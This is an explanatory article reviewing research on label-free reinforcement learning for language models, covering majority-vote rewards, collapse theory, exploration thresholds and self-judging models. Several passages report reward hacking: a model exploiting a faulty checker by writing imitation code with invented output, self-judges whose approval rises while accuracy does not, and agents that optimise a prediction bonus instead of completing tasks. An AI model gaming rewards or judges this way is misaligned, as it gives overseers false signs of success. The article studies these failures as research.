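To find out which kind of error a majority vote makes, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every sampled response. They could then compute the update for any reward using the same samples.

Even two verified updates differ in direction if they come from different problems, because most of each vector is specific to its problem. The researchers split the problems into two halves and measured the cosine between updates from different halves, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Let X be the cosine between a vote update and a verified update, Y the cosine between two verified updates, and Z the cosine between two vote updates. The corrected cosine, X/√(Y·Z), estimates how closely the two kinds of update would align if each were computed from unlimited problems. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly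 above 1.

| Model | Verified with verified (Y) | Vote with verified (X) | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

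On all five models, the corrected cosine is 1 within its margin of error. The alignments are consistent with this. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment of the verified vectors was 0.022 on problems where the majority was right and 0.0066 on problems where it was wrong. The average alignment of the vote's errors was 0.0004 or less, about what a purely random reward produces.

The comparison leaves out problems on which the samples are all right or all wrong, since verified rewards give no update there. This excludes 92 of 256 problems on Qwen3-4B-Base. A vote can still produce an update when the samples are all wrong but differ from each other. Including these problems hardly changed the corrected cosine (0.985, with an interval that contains 1), but it raised the misdirection within the batch from 0.43 to 0.75. A vote is therefore likely to be noisier on a very hard training set, where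 many problems have no correct sample.

### Same error rate, different pattern

The researchers next corrupted verified rewards for responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. They either flipped rewards at random or flipped about the same number by a rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the corrected cosine between each corrupted update and the uncorrupted one.

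| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| about 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| about 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

The rule favours short responses on every problem, so its errors add up. At 30% the update points partly away from the correct direction.

A majority vote gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of these responses. The rate is low because a wrong label does not make every reward wrong. If the right answer is 9 and the majority answer is 15, a response of 12 earns 0 under either label. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives an example from TTRL in which only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

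Confidence rewards did worse in the comparison because they favour the same kind of response on every problem. The self-certainty reward used by Intuitor had a corrected cosine of 0.90 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the shortfall came from response length, and controlling for length raised both values to about 0.96. On the two Llama models, the values were only 0.79 and 0.76 even after controlling for length.

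These measurements cover single updates, whereas *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) follows whole training runs on sums of decimal numbers, with deliberately faulty checkers. Moderate random errors in checking slowed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by a made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model mostly kept its correct reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off too low rather than collapsing. The share of wrong answers that the checker accepted at the start did not predict the outcome.

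Gupta and Joshi also conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, but one of their cases is less favourable to majority voting. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested labels that were a model's own wrong answers, which resemble wrong majorities. According to the review, these labels lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. So errors specific to each problem can still reduce accuracy over a full run, though only modestly at low error rates.

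### Why verified rewards still end ahead

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with vote rewards and once with verified rewards, each time for 26 steps of 256 problems in the same order. By step 20, the vote update delivered 98% of the verified update and pointed only 14° away from it. Single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24 points after training with vote rewards and by 26 with verified rewards. But the accuracy of a vote among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with vote rewards, compared with 84.5% with verified rewards.

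Training on votes corrected some errors. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority at the start. By step 20, 13 of these had a right one, about three times as many as expected by chance from drawing new samples. None of this explains why verified training did better. Doubling the batch did not clearly narrow the gap between the two methods, so the cause is probably not errors in the direction of updates that average out within a batch.

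Small errors might instead build up from one step to the next. Over nine steps of the majority-vote run, the average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for verified updates. The summed error grew slightly faster than it would have if the steps had been unrelated. By the formula for adding vectors, even this small alignment would begin to dominate the sum after about 33 steps (1/0.03), but the run ended before then.

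The same experiments bear on the remedy of taking the vote only once. At step 20, stored votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones: the majority answer was correct on 33% of problems, compared with 35% for fresh votes. Yet an update based on the stored votes delivered only 63% of the verified update. Fixed labels may therefore be stable partly because the model learns more slowly from them.

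### A bias that all problems share

Ding starts from N problems, each with two possible answers, A and B. The logit of A on problem i is

z_i = u_i + λ·v

Only training on problem i changes u_i, but training on any problem changes v. The number λ sets how strongly v affects each answer. In a language model, v could represent a habit such as favouring a particular number.

The majority vote pushes each logit by F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) on average, the single-problem formula from before. A given problem comes up in only a fraction of the updates, so u_i moves at an average speed proportional to F(z_i)/N. The shared v moves at every update. The factor λ enters twice, because v receives λ times the average push and then moves each logit by λ times its own change. Together,

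dz_i/dt = (η/N)·F(z_i) + η·λ²·⟨F⟩

where t counts updates, η is the learning rate and ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all problems.

If half the problems lean towards A with a logit of 0.5 and half lean towards B with a logit of −0.5, their pushes on v cancel. If every logit then shifts by 0.1 towards A, the A-leaning problems, now at 0.6, push towards A with a strength of 0.067, and the B-leaning problems, now at −0.4, push towards B with a strength of 0.047. The average push is about 0.01 towards A, so the shift grows.

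If the logits start at 2 and −2, the same shift leads to an average push of 0.004 towards B, so the shift shrinks. The boundary between growing and shrinking is at a logit of 1.317, where the favoured answer has a probability of 0.79. As long as the model is less certain than this about most problems, training amplifies a shared bias.

In the same model, verified rewards would correct the bias that the majority vote amplifies. Suppose A and B are each correct on half the problems, and the initial majority is right on 80% of them. The shift of 0.1 at logits of ±0.5 then produces an average push of 0.003 back towards B.

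### The critical number of problems

The shared bias starts to fade once the logits pass 1.317, because the model is also sharpening on each problem separately. Whether the model collapses depends on how large the bias has grown by then.

Let a be the size of the logits and w the shared shift. While w is small, it grows at the rate η·λ²·F′(a)·w, and a grows at the rate (η/N)·F(a). Dividing one by the other gives

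d(ln w)/da = λ²·N·F′(a)/F(a)

Adding this up from the initial a to 1.317, where F equals 0.096, gives the total growth:

ln(growth factor) = λ²·N·G, with G = ln[0.096/F(a)]

Each problem sharpens more slowly when N is larger, but the shared bias grows just as fast, so it has more time. Sampling noise supplies the initial bias. In Ding's simulations the model typically collapsed once λ²NG exceeded about 2.6, which means that the bias had grown roughly 13-fold. The critical number of problems is therefore about 2.6/(λ²G). Some illustrative values:

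| Initial logit a | Probability of favoured answer | G | λ | Critical number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.1 | about 500 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.2 | about 126 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.057 | 0.1 | about 4,500 |

In the simulation for the first row, the transition came at 536 problems. With fewer problems, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%, but with more, every problem ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%. The fitted threshold ranged from 2.1 to 3.6 across settings, so the formula gives only a rough estimate. Models that started with logits above 1.317 never collapsed, even when training lasted ten times as long. Making the batch 16 times larger only about doubled the critical number. With Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, the critical number still fell as 1/λ², but it was about nine times higher.

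The model may explain why only the larger training sets led to collapse in the experiments by He and colleagues. All their runs had the same number of updates, so with the smallest set, which had 32 problems, the language model trained on each problem 600 times and its answers soon settled. With 16,384 problems, it trained on each about once, so most answers remained unsettled. But nobody has measured λ in a language model, and the predicted threshold can fall almost anywhere depending on λ, so the match does not yet confirm the explanation quantitatively.

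Sharing parameters can also help prevent collapse. Training on one problem may make the model more certain of whatever answer it already favours on others, as happened in some of He and colleagues' experiments. All problems then leave the undecided range sooner. When Ding added this effect to the simulation with λ = 0.1 and an initial logit of 0.5, a strength of 0.05 was enough to prevent collapse at every size tested, up to 32,768 problems.

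### Removing and restoring the shared direction

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The network reads six digits and decides whether the first three add up to more than the last three. Ding trained it briefly with correct labels, to an accuracy between 82% and 92%, and then with majority votes alone.

One version of the network was designed to have no shared direction. It processed each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other, which cancelled any general preference for one answer. This version did not collapse in any of 168 runs.

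Ding then put the shared direction back as an adjustable constant added to the output. When the constant coupled the problems at least as strongly as each problem's training affected its own answer, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. At about a third of that strength, 132 of 168 collapsed. Adding the constant changed little else about the network at the start, so this is good evidence that a shared direction causes this kind of collapse. The number of problems also had the same effect in an ordinary version of the network, which in one setting never collapsed with 16 problems and always collapsed with 512 or more.

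The numerical predictions were much less successful. Before the label-free training began, Ding measured the couplings and initial logits of each network and put them into the simulation. The simulation correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse for 71% of the 154 combinations of network, settings and number of problems. Always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. The average predicted risk of collapse was 46%, but 71% of runs collapsed.

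The predictions were better at ranking runs by risk. Given one run that collapsed and one that did not, the simulation assigned the higher risk to the collapsed run 87% of the time. Still, one network had a G of 0.000, which implies almost no growth of the bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Some of these errors arise because the couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell to about a sixth of its initial strength in the first pass through the data. The couplings changed much less in the ordinary networks, so their unexpected collapses remain unexplained. The formula can't serve as a safety limit for a real network, and Ding did not test any pretrained language model.

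### Keeping the pooled answers balanced

To keep answers from all drifting the same way, a designer could reward the model for keeping them mixed. Ding adds a marginal-entropy bonus, β·H(p̄), where p̄ is the probability of A averaged over the batch and H is entropy. This bonus lets the model become certain about every problem as long as A and B stay equally common overall, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus spreads out the answers to each problem separately.

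Near the balanced state, the bonus changes the growth rate of the shared bias to

η·λ²·[F′(a) − 4β·p²(1 − p)²]

When the model is undecided (p = 1/2), F′ is 1/8 and p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the bracket is 1/8 − β/4, which is negative when β exceeds 1/2. A smaller β is enough when the model is more confident. In the simulations, a β of 1/2 or more prevented collapse with up to 8,192 problems and preserved accuracy.

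The bonus also stopped the Transformer from giving one answer to everything. Without it, 7 of 8 runs collapsed; with a β of at least 1/2, none of 24 did. But accuracy still fell to about chance. The network gave both answers about equally often and with high confidence, in a pattern unrelated to the sums. A network has other shared directions, which move many problems at once, some towards A and others towards B. When the bonus suppresses the strongest direction, the next one can grow in its place. Monitoring only the balance of answers would not have revealed the problem. The bonus is also unsuitable when the correct answers are not evenly distributed.

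### Do the two accounts conflict?

Most of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. A small sideways component barely changes a cosine, so even the narrowest interval in the five-model comparison, which starts at 0.988, allows a misdirected part about 16% as large as the correct part. The bias in Ding's model begins as sampling noise, so it could be far smaller than that and still grow. The time spans also differ, since the runs by Wilson and colleagues lasted 26 steps, whereas the SRT model on DAPO peaked only after 400 to 600.

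Wilson and colleagues themselves expect majority voting to fail when many problems share the same error, and Ding describes how errors that start out unrelated could become shared. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) helps define "shared" by classing a wrong answer as coherent if the model produces it by a process that does not depend on the problem. For example, a model that answers 0 to every question, whatever it asks, is repeating one error. Two problems may also both receive the answer 0 for unrelated reasons, and those errors could still cancel.

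The two accounts do differ in their practical advice. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, and warn that errors may accumulate if the model keeps returning to the same ones. In Ding's model, a larger set of problems makes collapse possible. Experiments by He and colleagues support Ding, at least for long training, because the problem sets their model returned to most often were the ones that stayed stable.

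Researchers still disagree about whether the errors of a majority vote stay incoherent throughout a long run. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment between steps of 0.03 for the errors and 0.4 for the verified updates. If both stayed constant, the accumulated error would level off at roughly a tenth of the accumulated verified update. That might slow learning, but it would hardly make a model answer 1 to every problem. Ding's explanation can hold in language models only if the shared part of the error grows during training.

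A direct test would be to train a pretrained language model on majority votes for about 1,000 steps, once with 128 problems and once with many thousands. At regular checkpoints, researchers would compute the vote update and the verified update from the same samples, then measure how much of the difference between them lies along directions that affect many problems at once, such as one that makes the answer 1 more likely on every problem. Ding's account predicts that with the large set this part grows faster and faster before accuracy falls. If it instead stays near the level that a random reward would produce until the collapse, the account is wrong for that model. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that training on verified rewards moves the weights mostly along one direction at a nearly constant speed, so steady learning should be easy to tell apart from accelerating growth.

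Researchers could also add a small bias to a checkpoint and see whether the next vote updates enlarge it while verified updates reduce it. To establish the cause of a collapse, they could remove the growing component from every update. Blocking one direction in the small Transformer let another take its place, so they would have to remove several before concluding that a collapse had a different cause.

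## How much exploration prevents collapse

Ding's marginal-entropy bonus keeps answers balanced across problems. Designers more often try to keep the answers to each problem varied, for example with an entropy bonus, a reward for rare answers or a higher sampling temperature. Researchers call such measures exploration. They usually choose its strength by trial and error, and it can easily be too weak. *EEPO* (2025) describes a GRPO run in which entropy collapsed within the first few steps despite an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001. Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong exploration must be when a model trains on a single problem and earns reward for agreeing with itself.

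### Three regimes

Suppose a problem has n possible answers, at least three, and the model gives answer i with probability p_i. Under the agreement reward, answer i earns p_i, so the average reward is S = Σ p_i². Exploration enters as an extra term in the training objective that pulls each probability towards 1/n with strength c. The logit of answer i then changes at the rate

dz_i/dt = p_i(p_i − S) + c(1/n − p_i)

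The reward raises answers that earn more than the average, and exploration lowers any answer with a probability above 1/n.

At the even split, neither the reward nor exploration pushes the logits. If chance raises one answer's probability by a small amount δ, the reward pushes that answer's logit up by about δ/n and exploration pushes it down by cδ. The disturbance therefore grows when c is below 1/n and dies out when c is above it.

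A policy that already has a leading answer is harder to pull back. Let the leader have probability M and let the others share the rest equally, with y = (1 − M)/(n − 1) each. The lead stays constant when all logits change at the same rate, which requires c = M + y − S. Substituting for y and S gives

c = n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M)

The lead shrinks if c is larger than this and grows if c is smaller. The right-hand side is largest at M = 1/2, where it equals n/(4(n − 1)), so every lead shrinks when c is above that value. The table shows the resulting regimes.

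| Strength of exploration | For n = 10 | Stable policies |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/n | below 0.10 | only collapsed ones |
| between 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)) | 0.10 to 0.28 | collapsed ones and the even split |
| above n/(4(n − 1)) | above 0.28 | only the even split |

"Collapsed" here means that one answer has more than half of the probability. Exploration keeps returning some probability to the other answers, so the leading answer does not reach certainty. With ten answers and c = 0.05, for example, its probability stops at 95%.

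### Prevention is cheapest early

Suppose there are ten answers, and the leading one has 30% of the probability while the others have about 8% each. The formula gives 10/9 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.23, so c, the strength of exploration, must be above 0.23 to bring the policy back to the even split. At c = 0.2, exploration is too weak and the leading answer climbs to 76%. If that answer had started at 20%, c = 0.2 would have been enough.

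| Leader's share at the start | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration needed | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Undoing a collapse requires c to be above 0.28, nearly three times the value needed to hold an even split. The gap widens with the number of answers. With 100 answers, c must be above 0.01 to hold an even split and above 0.25 to undo a collapse.

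Hwang and Hwang looked for this dependence on history in a language model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 64 multiple-choice questions by writing one of ten letters, which made it possible to compute its exact probabilities. With groups of 16 samples, the theory predicts boundaries at c = 0.088 and c = 0.243. When they started from a collapsed model and slowly raised c, it recovered between 0.240 and 0.243 in all four runs. When they started from a spread-out model and slowly lowered c, it collapsed between 0.103 and 0.119, slightly above the predicted 0.088, probably because of sampling noise. At c = 0.2, the same model could therefore be collapsed or spread out, depending on where it started. The upper boundary was less exact when c stayed fixed, and some collapsed models recovered at 0.18. This may be because the questions share parameters, which the theory leaves out.

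The researchers also tested a small network that chooses among 256 ordered actions, as some robot controllers do. Exploration there spreads probability to neighbouring actions, so the boundaries differ, but the network again had a range in which the outcome depended on the starting point. Changing the learning rate up to tenfold moved the threshold by at most 9%, but only when exploration was part of the training objective. When the researchers instead applied the smoothing separately after each update, the strength needed rose from 0.095 at a learning rate of 0.1 to 0.89 at a learning rate of 1, because a higher learning rate increases the reward's effect on each update but not the effect of the smoothing.

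*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar deadline in full TTRL runs. It tracks the MATH-500 problems on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse or stayed wrong. Early in training, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes on these problems. By the last third of training, it won almost none, and problems that had deteriorated rarely recovered.

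Lin and colleagues propose tracking the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, a warning sign that needs no answer key. This share rises while answers compete and drops once the votes settle, before accuracy visibly falls. Their method uses it to weaken updates on contested problems, give small rewards to minority answers that have a sizeable share of the votes, and skip many updates on problems that were contested but have since settled. It made three models 2 to 5 points more accurate than plain TTRL did, averaged over four mathematics tests.

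### Why a higher temperature changes only the speed

A model sampling at temperature τ first divides every logit by τ. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, and *EEPO* lists it among the usual ways to encourage exploration. But the agreement reward depends only on the probabilities that the model samples with. Hwang and Hwang prove that, if the update uses the same temperature, the divided logits follow the same equation as ordinary logits at τ = 1, only τ² times more slowly. The fixed points and their stability stay the same, so a higher temperature adds nothing to stop the leading answer from taking over.

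The trained model can even look more certain when sampled at temperature 1, because its logits are no longer divided by τ and so are τ times larger. In one simulation, the model needed 950 steps of training at temperature 1, but only 100 at temperature 2, before it gave one answer 99.9% of the time when sampled at temperature 1. Of 64 simulated conditions with various temperatures, 62 collapsed onto the same answer.

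### A bonus for rare answers

Pulling a policy towards the even split is more useful for calculation than in practice, because in the single-problem theory it prevents collapse only by making all answers equally likely. With ten possible answers, such a model is right 10% of the time. The required strength also depends on the reward. For a majority vote among 16 samples on a ten-answer problem, the boundaries rise to 0.36 and 0.77. The KL penalty in TTRL acts in much the same way, but by this comparison its coefficient of 0.001 is more than 300 times too small.

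A bonus for rare answers can leave the policy short of an even split between answers. If N of the G samples in a group give the same answer, each receives a bonus of c·ln(G/N). Whether the bonus prevents collapse depends on whether it is added before or after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose that 15 of 16 samples agree and one differs. Each agreeing sample earns 1 from the vote plus c·ln(16/15), and the lone sample earns c·ln 16. The lone sample earns more when c·ln 15 exceeds 1, which requires c to be above about 0.37. For a group of G samples, the threshold is 1/ln(G − 1).

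If the designer adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, GRPO scales both by the same factor, so the threshold does not change. In such a two-valued group, the lone sample's advantage is always either −3.87 or +3.87. A coefficient of 0.3 therefore leaves the group's update the same as it would be without a bonus, while 0.4 reverses it.

If the designer adds the bonus after the division, the division rescales only the vote reward. The vote reward's standard deviation in this group is 0.24, so the gap of 1 between the agreeing samples and the lone one becomes 4.13. The bonus keeps its original size, so c·ln 15 must now exceed 4.13, which requires c above 1.53. In an evenly split group the standard deviation is 0.5 and the gap only doubles, so preventing a collapse takes a smaller bonus than undoing one. Hwang and Hwang computed the exact thresholds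 for policies with one leading answer and equally likely others.

| Samples per group | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus before the division | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| After it, to prevent collapse (ten answers) | 1.45 | 1.07 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| After it, to prevent collapse (free-form answers) | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| After it, to undo collapse | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.95 |

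The coefficient needed to prevent collapse is therefore two to three times as large after the division as before it. The multiple-choice test covered both placements with all four group sizes. Every spread-out model collapsed at 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did at about 1.2 times.

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties in GRPO's loss also aren't divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so they weaken relative to the reward as a group approaches agreement. Leaving out the division avoids this problem, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that a variant called Dr. GRPO does so. Without the division, the threshold for the rare-answer bonus near collapse is again 1/ln(G − 1).

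However, adding an extra reward before the division can be unsafe. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tested agents that earned extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. All eleven runs that kept this reward and GRPO's ordinary division collapsed. In a simulated household, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed no tasks. When every attempt in a group fails, only the extra reward differs between attempts, and the division scales those differences up to full size, however small the reward's coefficient is. A rare-answer bonus avoids this problem when all the answers in a group are the same, because every sample then receives the same bonus.

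### More correct answers, less often given

Hwang and Hwang's most realistic test used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, with free-form solutions. They chose the problems so that about half of the initial majority answers were wrong. Each group had 8 samples, which puts the predicted threshold at 0.51 before the division and 1.38 after it. The table gives averages after 200 steps, in per cent. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single answer, and pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 samples is correct. For the last column, a separate model that scores reasoning steps picked one of 32 solutions.

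| Training | Problems collapsed | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.4 | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| TTRL without a bonus | 72.5 | 48.1 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| Bonus of 0.6 before the division | 0.6 | 36.5 | 71.0 | 56.9 |
| Bonus of 0.6 after the division | 71.7 | 48.7 | 57.2 | 52.8 |

The same coefficient prevented nearly every collapse when applied before the division but had almost no effect when applied after it. In further runs, the threshold for preventing collapse was between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, as predicted. The collapse figures exclude problems that began close to agreement or ended with many unreadable answers.

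The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but lowered pass@1 by almost 12 points compared with plain TTRL. Much of this difference comes from how often the model gives its most common answer. A collapsed model gives it nearly every time, so its single answers are about as accurate as its majority vote. With the bonus, the most common answer made up only 56% to 67% of the samples. Majority-vote accuracy over 32 samples was nearly the same, at 51.8% with the bonus and 50.4% without.

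For someone who can pick among the samples, the bonus recovered about half of what plain TTRL had lost, but the untrained model still did best. TTRL did not improve majority accuracy on these problems, so the result is weak evidence about easier sets. The useful range of coefficients was narrow. With a coefficient of 0.8 before the division, pass@1 fell to 24% in two runs, and in a third the model almost stopped giving readable answers.

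### Keeping a correct answer does not make it win

Hwang and Hwang prove that if exploration and reward treat all answers alike, the answers stay in the same order of probability. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40% and the correct one at 30%. To overtake the wrong answer, the correct one would first have to become equally likely. But equally likely answers always receive equal updates, so running the equation backwards from that point would make them equal at the start, which contradicts their starting probabilities. Such exploration can keep the correct answer likely enough that a verifier might find it, but cannot make it more likely than the wrong one.

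More votes do not help either if the model is usually wrong. For problems with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that the majority vote is wrong. If the model answers correctly 40% of the time, the bound is 72% for 64 samples and 99% for 256.

The proof covers average updates on one problem, so sampling noise and training on other problems can still reorder the answers. In the MATH-500 runs, about 15% of the wrong majority answers became right with the bonus and 10% without it, but six runs per condition are too few to establish a difference. A similar number of right majority answers became wrong.

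The reward must use something other than the vote count to favour a correct minority systematically. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use the model's uncertainty as it generates each solution. They divide each answer's count by the average token entropy of its solutions, and add a bonus for answers that are both rare and low in entropy. If eight samples give the answer 15 with an entropy of 0.5 and four give 12 with an entropy of 0.2, the division produces weights of 16 and 20, so 12 moves ahead. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 19.8% accuracy with this method, compared with 15.8% with TTRL. The method relies on correct minority answers having low entropy, and would also promote a wrong answer if its entropy were low enough.

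*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) rewards variety in reasoning but always rewards the majority answer more than any other. A majority answer earns between 0.5 and 1, and any other valid answer earns between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, solutions that differ more from the rest earn more. Averaged over six training setups and five tests, pass@1 was 5.3 points higher than with TTRL, and pass@16 was 11.8 points higher. So rewarding variety need not lower pass@1 if the reward never favours a minority answer over the majority. The choice of problems also helps explain the contrast with Hwang and Hwang, since TTRL alone already improved pass@1 in most of these setups. The method also includes an entropy bonus and a change to GRPO's clipping, but removing only the reward for novel reasoning when training on MATH-500 lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43%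 to 27%.

With verified rewards, the correct answer already has an advantage, so exploration only has to make the model try it. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) combined verified rewards with bonuses for rarely tried final answers, which improved pass@k for every k tested, including k = 1.

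## A model that judges its own answers

Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, so it is of little use for essays or advice. A language model can instead read a whole answer and grade it, and using the model in training as the grader takes the fewest extra resources. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They trained one network, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, both to write answers and to grade them.

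They first fine-tuned the network on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. Each later round had five steps.

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer three times, from 0 to 5, against a written list of criteria, and the three scores are averaged.
4. The best and worst answers to each prompt form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
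5. An algorithm called direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs, making each winner more probable relative to its loser.

The updated model writes and grades the answers in the next round, so the reward is self-dependent.

After two such rounds, the model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo in 20.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, up from 9.9%. The model also graded slightly better, agreeing with human rankings of paired answers 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%, although it had seen no new grading examples. But its answers more than doubled in length, which may have influenced GPT-4's judgments, and it gained little in mathematics and logic. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur.

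### Later versions and a drifting judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gives the same network a third role as a meta-judge, which compares two of the network's own judgements of one answer and picks the more accurate. DPO then trains the network's judging as well as its writing. To stop answers from growing longer, training treats the shortest answer among those with nearly the top score as the preferred one. Four rounds raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9% to 39.4%. With the same length control but no meta-judge, the win rate reached 35.5%.

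Training the judge also made it give higher scores. The meta-judge chose the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. On a fixed set of prompts, with answers from the original Llama model, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The same model wrote the answers each time, so the judge must have changed. DPO uses only the order of the answers, so an equal rise in every score would do no harm, but scores crowded near the maximum of 5 make good answers hard to tell apart. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

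*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator answers questions about each solution, and its answers determine the reward. When a model trained on its own evaluations for much longer than usual, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

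### Approval without accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's approval can diverge from correctness. The experiments used Qwen3 models on GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then trained it with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Zhou used an answer key only to measure accuracy, not for judging or training.

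On the 1,319 test questions, two rounds raised a 4-billion-parameter model's approval of its own answers from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. In runs of five rounds, approval stayed near 0.9 and accuracy still did not improve measurably.

To check that DPO was not responsible, Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with the answer key and changed nothing else. Approval then stayed level and accuracy rose by 0.03.

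### How large the gap can become

Let A be the model's accuracy. Let T be the true-positive rate, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and F the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Approval is then

P = A·T + (1 − A)·F

Subtracting A gives the gap between approval and accuracy:

P − A = (1 − A)·F − A·(1 − T)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything. F and T are then both 1, and the gap equals 1 − A.

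Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.21, and its judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the accuracy was already 0.79 × 0.65 − 0.21 × 0.04, or about 0.51. Training raised the share of wrong answers accepted to about 0.9 and the gap to 0.735, close to the limit of 0.791 that the starting accuracy allows. About 70% of the final gap was therefore present before training, because the judge was already too lenient.

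When the formula uses the current accuracy, the limit follows arithmetically because approval cannot exceed 1. The experiments can therefore show only how close a judge comes to the limit, although Zhou presents it as a falsifiable prediction.

| Model and task | Starting accuracy | Limit | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
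| 8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| 4B, GSM-Plus, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. The gap is small in both settings. On GSM-Plus, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the gap is small because there were few of them. The gap on TruthfulQA is negative because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

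The first two rows come from an artificial setting. Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode and asked for a short answer in a fixed format, to produce many errors on an easy task. The same 4-billion-parameter model gets about 93% right when it works through these problems, so the headline result is a poor guide to ordinary training on school mathematics.

Low accuracy also occurs naturally on hard tasks. Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning on, solved only about 30% of a set of recent programming problems, and as a judge it accepted 45% of its wrong programs. Zhou then had it write 16 programs per problem and keep one it approved. This selection exploited the judge's errors without any training. The gap rose from 0.20 with a single program to 0.59 with 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests hardly changed, from 0.27 to 0.29.

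### A frozen judge is fooled too

The same network writes and judges the answers, so approval might have risen because training made the judge more lenient, as in the meta-judge experiment. Or the judge might have stayed much the same while the wrong answers became more convincing.

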